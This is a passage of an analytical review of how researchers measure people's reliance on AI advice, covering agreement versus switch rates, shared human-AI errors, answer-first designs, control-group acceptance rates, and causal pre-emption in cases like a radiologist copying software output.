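If the hospital sends them both on a course about the dangers of trusting AI, the course will waste Dan's time, because he needs practice at reading X-rays. After a good refresher course in X-ray reading, he might make only 30 of these mistakes. His over-reliance rate would then drop to 30%, even though the advice affects him as much as before. So a fall in the over-reliance rate is as hard to interpret as the rate itself.

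The over-reliance rate does set an upper limit on how often the AI causes people to make errors. If Eva had agreed with only 5 of the 100 wrong recommendations, the AI could have caused at most 5 errors. A low rate therefore shows that the AI caused few errors, though a high rate doesn't show that it caused many.

### Why people make the same mistakes as the AI

Cases like Dan's are not unusual, because what misleads an AI often misleads people too, even when they haven't seen its advice. A harmless shadow can look like a fracture to both. If someone has a doctorate and a senior job but earns very little, both are likely to guess too high an income from a short profile.

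For questions with two answers, one can calculate how often this happens from people's unaided accuracy *h*, the AI's accuracy *q* and the baseline agreement *p*. The cases where both are right and the cases where both are wrong together make up *p*. The cases where both are right also outnumber the cases where both are wrong by *h* + *q* − 1. Subtracting one from the other and halving the result gives

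share of cases in which both are wrong = (*p* + 1 − *h* − *q*) ÷ 2.

Dividing this by 1 − *q*, the share of cases the AI gets wrong, gives people's unaided error rate on those cases. The table applies the formula to three tasks from *Beyond AI advice* and to the participants in *More Isn't Always Better* who had one AI adviser.

| Task | People's unaided error rate, all cases | Same, where the AI was wrong |
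|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 12% | 19% |
| Hotel reviews | 49% | 50% |
| Colonoscopy lesions | 23% | 51% |
| Income, reoffending and dating | 36% | 59% |

If people's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, the two columns would match. They nearly do for the hotel reviews, but on the colonoscopy clips, the endoscopists' error rate more than doubled where the AI was wrong. The percentages are approximate because they are calculated from rounded averages. For the book reviews, changing any input by one point would move the 19% by about three points.

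Recent language models show a similar overlap on harder questions. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions of the kind that arise when people supervise AI systems. The most common answer among three unassisted people was right on 62.5% of all the questions but on only 36.7% of those that Sonnet, an Anthropic model, got wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was wrong on about 31% of questions. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, so people working alone could have corrected less than a third of its errors.

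Some of these questions had more than two answers, so some committees may have been wrong in a different way from the model. Shi and colleagues also chose data sets on which both people and models make mistakes. Still, one of their conditions suggests that the model's wrong answers appealed to people for reasons other than deference. Raters saw up to three of the model's candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale, and did not know which one the model ranked first. When the top-ranked candidate was wrong and another was right, only 11% of the raters who picked a candidate picked the right one in a data set on deceptive AI behaviour, and 16% in a data set on values. Random picks would have been right at least a third of the time. The raters could not have been following a ranking they couldn't see, although the top-ranked candidate may have had a more persuasive rationale.

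The overlap is far from complete. In Shi and colleagues' data, the correlation between the committees' errors and the models' was 0.41, where 1 would mean that they failed on exactly the same questions. The errors of two AI models, Sonnet and Google's Gemini, were more strongly correlated with each other (0.60). People were relatively good at correcting the model on questions about deceptive AI behaviour.

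The overlap may be hard to reduce by instructing the AI differently. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports positively correlated errors between people and language models in two forecasting data sets. The researchers prompted the models to predict and correct human errors, to argue against the obvious answer, or to use different information. The correlation stayed positive except when the models were prompted to argue against the obvious answer on one of the two data sets.

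### Wrong advice across ten data sets

The averages in *Beyond AI advice* show how much of a typical over-reliance rate might be shared errors. The AI was wrong in 23 of every 100 cases. The person's unaided answer was right in 13 of those, so in the other 10 the person would have made the AI's mistake anyway. People who started with the right answer kept it 80% of the time, so they switched to the wrong advice in 2.6 of the 13 cases.

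Final decisions therefore matched wrong advice in about 12.6 cases out of 23, or 55%. Switching accounts for 11 of those percentage points and shared errors for the other 44. A researcher who had only the final decisions would report that people over-relied on more than half of the wrong advice, even though about four fifths of those errors would have occurred without the advice.

In the researchers' tie-break procedure, the second person never sees the AI's answer. Yet in the same data, when the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person gave the AI's wrong answer 53% of the time. People who saw the wrong advice after reaching the right answer switched to it 20% of the time. Measuring reliance by agreement would imply that people relied on the advice more when they had never seen it. The difference is that the people who saw the advice had already found the right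 answer, whereas the second person still had to find it, often on a difficult case.

These numbers are rounded averages from separate statistical models, and they don't fit together perfectly. If first readers were right on 13 of the 23 cases the AI got wrong, their accuracy on those cases was 57%. Second readers' accuracy on the disputed cases was 47%, but it should have been at least as high as the first readers', since someone had already got each of those cases right. The averages probably give different weights to different tasks.

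The definition of wrong advice is also broad in places. For the news headlines, the researchers followed the original study in counting "unsure" as an error. The AI answered "unsure" for 65% of the true headlines, and about two thirds of its "errors" in that data set were answers of this kind. Where the researchers inferred switching from a control group, they also set some impossible estimates to zero.

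Another calculation in the same paper suggests that the AI did even less harm. When the AI was wrong, people with advice were only about 5 points less accurate than people without it. That would put the AI's share of the over-reliance rate closer to a tenth than a fifth. By either calculation, most of the agreement with wrong advice came from people's own mistakes.

### Experiments that look for induced errors

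Wrong advice can still do harm. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them, and researchers who study it have often looked directly for errors that the advice induced. One method is to count the cases in which people give up a right answer for wrong advice. Von Felten and colleagues use "over-reliance" to mean only these cases. In a systematic review of automation bias, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) cite a finding that clinicians did this in 6% of cases. The equivalent in *Beyond AI advice* is 2.6% of all cases.

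Teams answering questions with AI help in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) made even fewer such errors. When they started out right, they switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 1.7% of cases. This rose to more than 10% when the AIs agreed with each other on a wrong answer.

Such figures look small beside over-reliance rates of 50% or 60%, partly because they are shares of all cases, including those where the AI is right and can't mislead anyone. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases and people give up a right answer for its wrong one in 6% of all cases, they do so in 60% of the cases where it is wrong.

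Another method is to compare people who receive wrong advice with people who receive none. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, had 120 medical students prescribe medicines on a simulated system that was supposed to warn them of dangerous prescriptions. When the system failed to give a needed warning, the students missed the danger more often than when they had no warning system, by 25 to 33 percentage points depending on the version of the task. Shared errors can't explain this increase, because students working without the system would have made them too.

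The students also acted on 52% to 66% of false warnings. This is only an agreement rate, but it is better evidence of reliance than most, because few people would imagine the same nonexistent danger on their own. Researchers who simulate an AI can make agreement similarly informative by placing its mistakes on easy cases, but a real AI's mistakes tend to fall on hard ones.

With a comparison group that works without AI, researchers can estimate induced errors even when the cases are hard. Judging by that group in Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment, showing suggestions immediately led participants to give about 41 fewer correct answers for every 100 questions on which the AI erred.

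Shi and colleagues found a smaller drop. Committees that saw the model's candidate answers were right on 20.6% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, compared with 36.7% for unassisted committees. The assisted committees therefore got 79% of these questions wrong, but the unassisted committees also got 63% wrong. Overall accuracy was similar, at 62.5% without assistance and 61.7% with it, because the assisted committees did better on the questions that Sonnet got right. Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so other differences between the conditions may have contributed.

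Xu and colleagues infer from weaker evidence that seeing a model's answers induced over-reliance. On questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues base their inference on this difference, but if wrong answers had misled people on balance, accuracy should have fallen on those questions, and if anything it rose. We would expect a smaller benefit when the answers contain less correct information. Some participants may still have copied a wrong answer while others benefited from the model's second suggestion, but the average change in accuracy cannot show this.

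### Differences between randomly assigned groups

The defence of agreement from random assignment is stronger. If two groups have the same baseline agreement *p*, and *A* and *s* again stand for the agreement and switch rates, the baseline cancels when one agreement rate is subtracted from the other:

*A*₁ − *A*₂ = (1 − *p*)(*s*₁ − *s*₂).

The group that agrees more must therefore switch more. In the earlier bank example, where the baseline was 70%, the two groups' agreement rates of 76% and 85% imply switch rates of 20% and 50%.

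Without the baseline, though, the bank could not tell how much more willing the second group was to switch, or how far either group depended on the AI. The nine-point gap in agreement came from a 30-point gap in switching. If the baseline had been 40%, the same agreement rates would have implied switch rates of 60% and 75%, a gap of only 15 points. So an interface that raises agreement by nine points on one task hasn't necessarily had more effect than one that raises it by four points on another.

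In the loan experiment by Jakubik and colleagues, participants who saw predicted profits followed 70.9% of the wrong recommendations, and those who saw only the recommendation followed 62.0%. Differences between the loans cannot explain this gap, because the researchers assigned displays at random and gave everyone the same loans. They say the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.14), but if it is real, the display caused it. The comparison still doesn't explain the 62.0% that both groups seem to share, which is much larger than the 8.9-point gap between them.

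Measuring agreement also makes an effect harder to detect. By chance, people in one group start out agreeing with the AI more often than people in another, which obscures differences in switching. If decisions are independent, a researcher who measures agreement needs roughly *A*/*s* times as many decisions as one who measures switching. In the bank's case, *A* averages about 80% and *s* about 35%, so measuring agreement would take more than twice as many decisions. Cases of initial agreement contribute mostly noise, which partly answers the complaint that the switch rate wastes data by discarding them. The loss of sensitivity also fits the results of Yin and colleagues, who found differences after feedback in switching but not in agreement.

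Random assignment makes the people and the cases comparable, but an intervention can still change what people would have thought without the advice. Someone who has to wait for the AI's suggestion, as some of Buçinca and colleagues' participants did, may study the photograph and work out an answer that they would otherwise have got wrong. They then agree with fewer of the AI's mistakes because they are better at the task, even if they are just as ready to defer to the AI when they disagree with it. Paying people more for correct answers could have the same effect. The agreement rates in such experiments still show that the intervention worked, but not that it worked by reducing the AI's influence.

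### Groups with different baselines

Many interesting comparisons are between groups that were not randomly assigned, such as experts and novices. Suppose that, without advice, experts would give the same answer as the AI in 90% of cases and novices in 60%. Suppose also that when their own answer differs from the AI's, experts switch to the AI's answer 10% of the time and novices 50%.

| | Baseline agreement | Switch rate | Final agreement | Decisions changed per 100 |
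|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 90% | 10% | 91% | 1 |
| Novices | 60% | 50% | 80% | 20 |

The experts hardly use the AI, and it changes twenty times as many of the novices' decisions. But the experts agree with it more often, so comparing agreement rates would wrongly suggest that they rely on it more. The same error can arise when comparing two hospitals with different patients, or one hospital before and after a software update that makes the AI more accurate.

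Splitting the advice by whether it was correct does not fully solve this, because experts and novices also make different numbers of mistakes without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, to establish the system's credibility, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

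| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy with right suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The review concludes that experience weakened the effect of wrong suggestions but did not remove it. However, these figures compare readings made with right suggestions to readings made with wrong ones, not to readings made without any, so part of each gap could come from the right suggestions helping. The very experienced radiologists may also have done better with wrong suggestions because they would have misread fewer of those mammograms on their own.

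Differences in unaided accuracy are unlikely to explain the whole gap here. If all the radiologists were equally likely to abandon a right answer when they saw a wrong suggestion, the very experienced group would need to have been 2.3 times as accurate unaided as the inexperienced group on those 12 mammograms (45.5 ÷ 19.8). Yet the two groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right. Experience probably did help people resist the AI, but the table lacks the unaided accuracies needed to work out how much.

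### Panels of AI advisers

*More Isn't Always Better* compares randomly assigned groups and also compares different kinds of case. Its design was sequential, so readers can check both comparisons against people's first answers. In the main experiment, 260 people each made 50 predictions about one topic: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone wanted a second date. The researchers randomly assigned each person one, three or five AI advisers. Each adviser was a simple model that got 35 of the 50 cases right. With several advisers, agreement meant giving the same answer as the majority.

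In the reoffending task, average agreement rose from 80% with one adviser to 85% with five, which was statistically significant. The switch rate rose from 33% to 40%, which was not. The researchers concluded that the rise in agreement did not indicate more reliance, because no other measure rose significantly.

The average agreement and switch rates imply that baseline agreement was about 70% with one adviser and 75% with five. Random assignment gave the groups similar participants and the same defendants, but the baselines still differed because the majority verdict of five models is different advice from the verdict of one. If only the switch rate had changed, agreement would have risen to 82% instead of 85%. The other three points would have appeared even if people had treated five advisers as they treated one.

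The comparison between unanimous and divided panels has a larger problem, because nobody assigned which profiles would get unanimous advice, which depended on whether the advisers agreed. The next table gives the results for panels of three, with baselines calculated in the same way.

| Task | Panel | Final agreement | Switch rate | Implied baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 97% | 84% | 81% |
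| Income | Divided | 73% | 44% | 52% |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 91% | 56% | 80% |
| Reoffending | Divided | 70% | 28% | 58% |
| Dating | Unanimous | 93% | 63% | 81% |
| Dating | Divided | 67% | 35% | 49% |

Before seeing any advice, participants agreed with about 80% of the unanimous verdicts but only 50% to 60% of the majority verdicts of divided panels. This is probably because some profiles clearly suggest one answer, which both the models and the participants chose. Participants were also more confident in their first answers on unanimous cases in the income and dating tasks, though not in the reoffending task. The researchers note that advice did not raise accuracy on the unanimous income cases, probably because accuracy was already high.

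In the income task, agreement was 24 points higher with unanimous panels than with divided ones, but it would still have risen from 73% to almost 90% if participants had been no more willing to switch. The agreement rates alone could therefore lead a reader to overestimate the effect of unanimity. The switch rates are better support for the researchers' conclusion that people gave way more often to unanimous panels. Unanimous panels also seem to have induced errors more easily. In the income task, participants who started with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time against a unanimous panel that was wrong, compared with 60% against a divided one.

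The researchers attribute this partly to pressure to conform. As evidence, they correlated switching with how much pressure people felt and how intelligent they thought the AI was. Only three of the 18 correlations for the main experiment were significant, and about one would be expected by chance. Some participants wrote that they felt they should go along with the majority. But even the switch rates compare different cases. A participant who disagrees with three models about an obvious profile may have misread it, and can easily correct that mistake without any pressure.

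A fairer comparison would be between responses to the same profile when the panel was unanimous and when it was divided. The experiment may already contain the data for this. Each participant received a random selection of models, so the same profile could have had a unanimous panel for one person and a divided one for another.

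## Whether the unaided answer can be recovered without changing behaviour

Asking people to answer before they see an AI's advice can show how often they would have agreed with it anyway, which neither splitting advice by correctness nor comparing groups can do. But answering first may also change how people use the advice, so defenders of concurrent designs object that the results may not apply to a workplace where nobody answers first.

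The opposing view is that agreement can't be interpreted without an unaided answer. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* argues that reliance is hard to conceive of unless people can make their own prediction. In its illustrative study, 200 people judge 20 defendants on their own, then judge the same 20 with AI advice.

Both views could be right. The dispute is then about how much giving a first answer changes behaviour, and whether researchers can estimate unaided answers from other data.

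### What happens when people answer first

The veterinary radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often, as the objection predicts. Tejeda and colleagues found much less difference between the two designs when they ran them as separate image-sorting experiments, with 60 participants in the concurrent one and 75 in the sequential one. Each participant worked with one of three AIs, and the table gives the accuracy of their final answers.

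| AI's accuracy | Advice shown immediately | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Below the average person's | 57% | 56% |
| About the same | 62% | 61% |
| Above the average person's | 68% | 65% |

The data from Tejeda and colleagues are too limited to establish their conclusion that the choice of design makes no important difference to how people use AI advice. Only 20 people in the first experiment and 25 in the second used each AI, and all three gaps are in the same direction. Similar accuracy also doesn't imply similar use of advice. If a person and an AI disagree on 30 images and each is right on ten of them, the person will get ten right whether they always switch or never switch. The reanalysis by Schoeffer and colleagues did find lower adherence among people who answered first.

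Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis*, asked people recruited online to estimate how likely offenders were to be arrested again. Some saw a statistical tool's risk estimate together with the offender's description, while others gave their own estimate before seeing the tool's. Answering first seems to have moved people towards the advice, since their final estimates were significantly closer to the tool's than the other group's were. Psychologists might expect the opposite, with those who saw the tool's number from the start "anchoring" on it, meaning that they start from it and adjust too little. The two groups performed almost equally well, although in an earlier experiment by Green and Chen on a similar task, people who answered first performed better.

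One possible explanation is that asking for a second estimate just after showing the tool's number suggests to people that their first one needs changing. They may not have been very attached to it, since they spent a median of ten seconds on each case. Participants moved their risk estimates substantially towards the tool's but rarely changed their yes-or-no predictions to match it, so a researcher who had recorded only the predictions would have seen little influence.

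In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) found that answering first made people use an AI more. They gave 130 people two puzzles that tend to prompt a quick wrong answer, each with five options. Participants with access to ChatGPT could click on up to three ready-made questions, and its replies were always accurate. People chose the right option 33% of the time without ChatGPT, 49% when they had it from the start, and 67% when they could answer before using it. The last group also clicked on about twice as many questions per person as the group with ChatGPT from the start (1.33 against 0.63).

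Trying a puzzle alone may have shown people that they needed help. But those who answered first also saw each puzzle twice, and no group did so without ChatGPT, so some of their improvement may have come from reconsidering their answers. ChatGPT was never wrong, so the experiment could not test whether they would also have accepted more bad advice. Their first answers were right 38% of the time, fairly close to the 33% for people without ChatGPT, so first answers may be a reasonable substitute for unaided ones even when giving them changes what people do next.

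### A misleading comparison in face matching

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, compared several ways of timing advice. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man. A face-recognition model judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly. In the experiment that asked for first answers, 86 people judged 40 pairs without advice, 40 with the model's prediction on screen, and 40 in a "conditional" version, where they answered first and saw the prediction only if it contradicted them.

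The paper reports that people followed advice less in the conditional version, and concludes that delayed or selective advice can reduce over-reliance while increasing under-reliance. This result comes from the decisions in which participants saw advice. When the prediction was always on screen, those decisions included every pair on which participants would have agreed with the model anyway, but in the conditional version they included only disagreements. The paper is therefore comparing an agreement rate with a switch rate, and the switch rate would be lower even if people treated the advice the same way in both versions.

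Kokje and colleagues acknowledge that agreement was higher in the conditional version when they counted all the pairs. The figures below follow from their published percentages. The switch rates in the first column assume that people would have given the same unaided answers in both versions. That is plausible because the same people took part in both, and the researchers rotated the pairs between the versions.

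| | Advice always shown | Advice shown after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Final agreement when the AI was right | 94% | 96% |
| Final agreement when the AI was wrong | 28% | 38% |
| Switch rate when the AI was right | 43% | 59% |
| Switch rate when the AI was wrong | 4% | 16% |
| Correct final decisions | 92% | 93% |

People seem to have followed both right and wrong advice more often when they answered first, the opposite of the paper's conclusion. The figures for wrong advice are less certain because they come from only 258 decisions in each version. We can't attribute the difference to answering first, because participants in the conditional version were also told that the AI disagreed with them, a strong hint to reconsider.

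Another experiment in the same paper did not ask for a first answer. Eighty people could press a key to see the prediction, and did so in 26.5% of the trials where they had the option. In the other 73.5%, they never saw the prediction, so it could not have caused any agreement. But we cannot know what people would have answered without it in the trials where they did look. The design also changes behaviour. When the AI was right, people were less accurate if they had to ask for its prediction than if they always saw it.

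In these studies, answering first sometimes lowered agreement and sometimes raised it, so researchers can't apply a standard correction to a sequential study's results to learn what would have happened in a concurrent one.

### Estimating unaided answers from other trials

Tejeda and colleagues instead estimate what people who saw the advice from the start would have answered without it. Their concurrent experiment used 256 photographs in 16 categories, including chairs, trucks and elephants, with eight levels of visual noise. Participants alternated between runs of 48 images with advice and 16 without. Because the researchers randomised the order, some people judged each image with the AI's advice and others judged it without.

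The first step is to estimate each person's skill and each image's difficulty from the unaided trials. Someone who recognises images that defeat most people is probably skilled, and an image that defeats skilled people is probably hard. The researchers estimate both with an item-response model, a type of model common in educational testing. If *h* is the probability that a particular person would recognise a particular image unaided, then

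log(*h* ÷ (1 − *h*)) = (discrimination × skill) − difficulty,

where an image's discrimination is how sharply it separates skilled people from unskilled ones.

The second step is to predict unaided answers to images that the person saw only with advice. The model gives the right category a probability of *h* and divides the rest equally among the 15 wrong ones, so each has a probability of (1 − *h*)/15.

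The third step is to find the switch rate, *s*, that best explains the answers people gave with advice. The model assumes that they keep an answer the AI shares and otherwise switch with probability *s*. The probability that their final answer matches the AI's is therefore

*h* + (1 − *h*)*s* when the AI is right, and

(1 − *h*)/15 + [1 − (1 − *h*)/15]*s* when the AI is wrong.

These are versions of the earlier equation for the agreement rate, but with a separate baseline for each person and image.

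Suppose we estimate from the unaided trials that a participant would recognise 40% of images at a certain noise level. With advice, she matches the AI on 70% of the images the AI gets right. The extra 30 points must come from the 60% she would have got wrong, so her switch rate is 50%. When the AI is wrong, she would have picked the same wrong category by herself only 4% of the time. If she switches at the same rate on these images, she will match the AI 52% of the time, nearly always because she switched.

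The full model lets the switch rate vary with the AI's accuracy and confidence, and with how confident the person would have been unaided. It also estimates individual differences, using the group's overall pattern to steady estimates for people with little data. To simplify the calculation, the researchers first fixed each unaided answer and confidence level at its most likely value, then estimated the switch rates. This ignores some of the uncertainty about what people would have answered.

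### How far to trust the model

In the sequential experiment, Tejeda and colleagues could observe switching directly. As they had inferred from the concurrent experiment, people switched more when they were unsure, when the AI was confident and when they had a more accurate AI. The sizes of some effects differed. When tested on held-out answers, the model also somewhat underpredicted how much advice improved accuracy.

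This is encouraging, but the comparison partly depends on the disputed question of whether answering first changes how often people switch. If it does, an accurate model of the concurrent experiment should not match the sequential one exactly, so the differences in size could be errors in the model or real effects of the design. A more direct test would hide some people's first answers from the model and compare its predictions with the real answers.

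The model accounts well for coincidental agreement on images that are easy for everyone. It estimates a separate difficulty for each image, so it predicts that people will match the AI on easy ones without any influence. It accounts less well for shared mistakes, because it treats people's errors as evenly spread across the wrong categories. A blurred cat may look like a dog to both the participant and the AI. If half of the participant's unaided errors were the same as the AI's, she would match its wrong answers 30% of the time unaided, instead of the 4% implied by evenly spread errors. A final agreement rate of 52% would then imply a switch rate of 31%, not 50%.

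The model also assumes that people's own skill is the same whether or not advice is on screen. Someone who stops examining the images when the AI is present will look like someone who often switches answers. This seems acceptable if the aim is to measure influence, since the advice did change that person's answers, but it would be misleading as a description of their thinking, because they never had an answer to switch from.

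A workplace using this method would have to turn the AI off for some cases, as the researchers did for a quarter of the images, and that might change how staff use it. Raji and Liu (2025) point out in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that people like to decide consistently, so a judge who sees a risk score in only some cases may pay less attention to it than one who always sees it.

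Suppose the score recommends detention in 20 out of 100 cases where a judge would otherwise release the defendant, and never recommends the reverse. A judge who always sees the score follows it in 70% of these conflicts, but one who sees it in half of cases follows it in only 50% of the conflicts where it is shown. Always showing the score would then add 14 detentions per 100 cases, but an experiment that showed it in a random half of each judge's cases would put the increase at only 10. Raji and Liu also describe conditions under which such an experiment would overestimate the effect. Their evidence consists of mathematical models and simulations based on a real trial. The simulations assume that exposure changes judges' behaviour, so the evidence shows only that the problem could be serious.

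### Using a control group

A simpler method doesn't require anyone to work both with and without advice. *Beyond AI advice* uses it for four of its ten data sets (the hotel reviews, book reviews, beer reviews and news headlines), in which one group of people saw the AI's advice and a separate control group did not. For each case, the researchers calculate how far the advice shifted people's answers and divide this by how far it could have shifted them:

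acceptance rate = (agreement with advice − agreement in the control group) ÷ disagreement in the control group.

Suppose an AI labels a hotel review deceptive. In the control group, which doesn't see the advice, 40% of people call the review deceptive and 60% do not. Among people who see the advice, 70% call it deceptive. The advice has shifted answers by 30 points out of a possible 60, so the acceptance rate is 50%.

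This calculation needs no assumption about how mistakes are distributed across the possible answers. If a review misleads people in the same way as the AI, the control group's answers will reflect that. The people with advice can also work normally, without answering before they see the advice or going without the AI on some cases. The method requires the two groups to be alike, which random assignment should ensure if they are large enough. Like the influence index, it measures only net movement, so opposite changes can cancel out.

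The group with advice will sometimes, by chance, agree with the AI less than the control group does, which makes the rate negative. The researchers set such values to zero, on the grounds that moving away from advice means rejecting it. But this removes only the negative chance errors, so the average comes out too high.

The effect can be large when few people judge each case, and each hotel review had only five unaided answers. Suppose five other people see each review with advice they ignore, and everyone has an even chance of agreeing with the AI. The true acceptance rate is zero, but setting negative rates to zero and then averaging across reviews would give about 19%. Keeping the negative rates would give about −19%, because a chance drop in agreement produces a huge negative rate when only one person in the control group disagreed. It would be better to divide the sum of the shifts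 for all the reviews by the sum of the control group's disagreements, which would give zero on average in this example. The distortion should be smaller for the other three data sets, where dozens of people judged each item.

The researchers also enter zero when everyone in the control group agrees with the AI, although the acceptance rate is then undefined because nobody had an answer to switch from. If this happened for four reviews out of ten, and people accepted the advice in half of their disagreements on the other six, the average would be 30% instead of 50%. This error probably matters most for right advice on easy cases, such as the book reviews, which the original researchers chose to be unambiguous. It lowers the average while the treatment of negative values raises it, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

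### From rates to a single decision

In the hotel example, 70 of every 100 people given advice agreed with the AI, and about 40 would have given the same answer without the advice. The advice therefore accounts for about 30 of the 70 matches. If all we know about a participant is that she agreed, there is about a 43% chance that the advice changed her answer.

The model by Tejeda and colleagues can be more specific because it accounts for individual skill. Suppose two people and the AI all correctly label a noisy picture as a bear, and each person switches to the AI's answer in half of their disagreements with it. One person would have recognised the bear unaided 90% of the time, the other only 10%. The probability that the match with the AI came from switching is about 5% for the first person and 82% for the second. But about 18 of every 100 matches like the second person's would come from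 people who had recognised the bear unaided, and neither method could identify which ones.

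## Whether people can rely on advice that leaves their decision unchanged

Even a perfect record of what people would have answered without the AI might not show who relied on it. Suppose software marks a fracture on a wrist X-ray, and Fay, a radiologist at the end of a long shift, reports the fracture without looking at the image. The bone has snapped in two, so she would have reported a fracture if she had looked. She relied on the advice about as completely as anyone could, even though it did not change her decision.

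Fay's case is the most serious problem for anyone who equates reliance with a changed decision. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* holds that the level of reliance "cannot be defined" when the person and the AI recommend the same answer, which rules out cases like hers. The weaker rule of von Felten and colleagues allows such cases because it concerns only what researchers can infer.

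### Pre-emption

Philosophers have long argued about cases like this. A common test for causation, also used in law, is whether the outcome would have happened "but for" the supposed cause. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a well-known example where the test fails. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Suzy's throw plainly caused the bottle to break, but it fails the but-for test because the bottle would have broken without it.

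This is called pre-emption, in which a cause produces an outcome that a backup would otherwise have produced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) has an example closer to Fay's. Two assassins aim at a dictator, and one holds fire when he sees the other shoot. Fay's own examination was the backup, like the assassin who held fire. It would have led to the same report, but she never began it because the software had already given her an answer.

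Halpern deals with pre-emption by keeping fixed what the backup actually did and then removing the supposed cause. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we keep that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. If we instead keep fixed that Suzy's rock hit and remove Billy's throw, the bottle still breaks, so his throw was not a cause.

Fay did not examine the X-ray. If we remove the software's mark and she still doesn't examine the image, she has no grounds for reporting a fracture, so the mark caused her report. Suppose another radiologist, Gus, studies the same image, sees the break and ignores the mark. If we remove the mark, he still sees the break and reports a fracture. Fay and Gus gave the same final answer and would have given the same unaided answer, but only Fay's report came from the software.

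Changing what the advice says is another way to tell them apart. The philosopher David Lewis described a major and a sergeant who both shout "Advance!" at the same moment. The soldiers obey the major because he outranks the sergeant. They would have acted differently if the major had given a different order, but not if only the sergeant had. Similarly, if the software had called the wrist normal, Fay would have reported a normal wrist and Gus would not.

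Fay's report therefore did not depend on whether she received advice, but it did depend on the content of that advice. Some philosophers hold that every causal claim compares one thing happening with another happening instead. Comparing Fay's decision with her unaided answer compares receiving the advice "fracture" with receiving no advice. That comparison suits a hospital deciding whether to buy the software, but not one that wants to know whether Fay checks the software's output.

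### Changing a decision and replacing the work behind it

Reliance can therefore mean that the advice changed the decision, or that the person used the advice in place of their own examination. The table gives an example of each combination, and in all four the radiologist agrees with the software.

| | Would have given the AI's answer anyway | Would have given a different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Examined the image | Saw an obvious break | Missed a faint line, then saw it after the software marked it |
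| Copied the advice | Reported an obvious break without looking | Reported a faint line without looking |

An agreement rate doesn't show whether a person copied the AI's advice or whether the advice changed their decision. Knowing the person's unaided answer shows only whether the decision changed, so someone whose decision stayed the same may still have copied the advice.

People can rely on advice in place of their own judgment far more often than the advice changes their decisions. If Fay, a radiologist, copies the software's answer on 100 X-rays and would have reached the same answer by herself on 90 of them, the advice changes 10 decisions but replaces her examination 100 times. The hospital has reason to care about the other 90 because it believes that both she and the software checked them.

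A sequential design makes copying hard to observe, because Fay has to look at the image to give a first answer, unless she guesses. The studies that best show which decisions the advice changed therefore tend to prevent the copying that this objection describes.

### Confidence after the AI agrees

Campagner and colleagues look for effects of advice when a person's answer stays the same. Participants rated their confidence before and after seeing the AI's answer, on a six-point scale for the knee scans and spinal X-rays and a four-point scale for the endoscopy clips. The researchers count a rise in confidence as appropriate reliance if the person and the AI were both right from the start, and a fall in confidence if both were wrong. They reason that the advice had an effect even though the person kept the same answer.

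Their score adds these cases to those in which the person accepted a correction or gave the right answer when the AI was wrong, then divides the total by the number of recommendations. Ana, from the worked example, scores 30% from her answers alone, for cases 6, 7 and 10. If her confidence also moved in the right direction in all five cases of initial agreement, she would score 80% with the same ten answers.

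A change in confidence doesn't show that the diagnosis depended on the advice. It can still matter in practice, since a more confident radiologist may decide against a follow-up scan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a forest that would have caught fire in January but, because of December rain, burns in February instead. The rain affected when the fire happened, but most people would not say that it caused the fire. Similarly, the AI's agreement can make someone more confident in a diagnosis without being the reason they made it. Participants in the endoscopy study also watched each clip again when they saw the AI's markings, and the second viewing alone could have changed their confidence.

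The researchers also compare the score with the one expected by chance, assuming that confidence is equally likely to rise or fall and never stays the same. In the MRI study, the published figures imply that confidence moved in the direction that counts toward the score in only about a sixth of the cases that began and ended in agreement. The radiologists scored well below chance, which Campagner and colleagues take as one sign that the radiologists overlooked correct advice too often. But most of the shortfall comes from these unchanged decisions, and it may only mean that many radiologists gave the same confidence rating twice. Anyone who started at six out of six could not have gone higher.

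### Estimating the work people hand over

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, estimate how much work a person would have done without an AI tool, rather than what answer they would have reached. They record people's keystrokes, mouse actions and screens, and use software to group these into steps such as writing code or testing a page. A language model, GPT-5.2, identifies the steps that involved AI. It replaces each one with the steps that an average user would have needed without the tool. If the person took *n* steps and the reconstructed version has *m*, then

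offloading score = (*m* − *n*) ÷ *m*.

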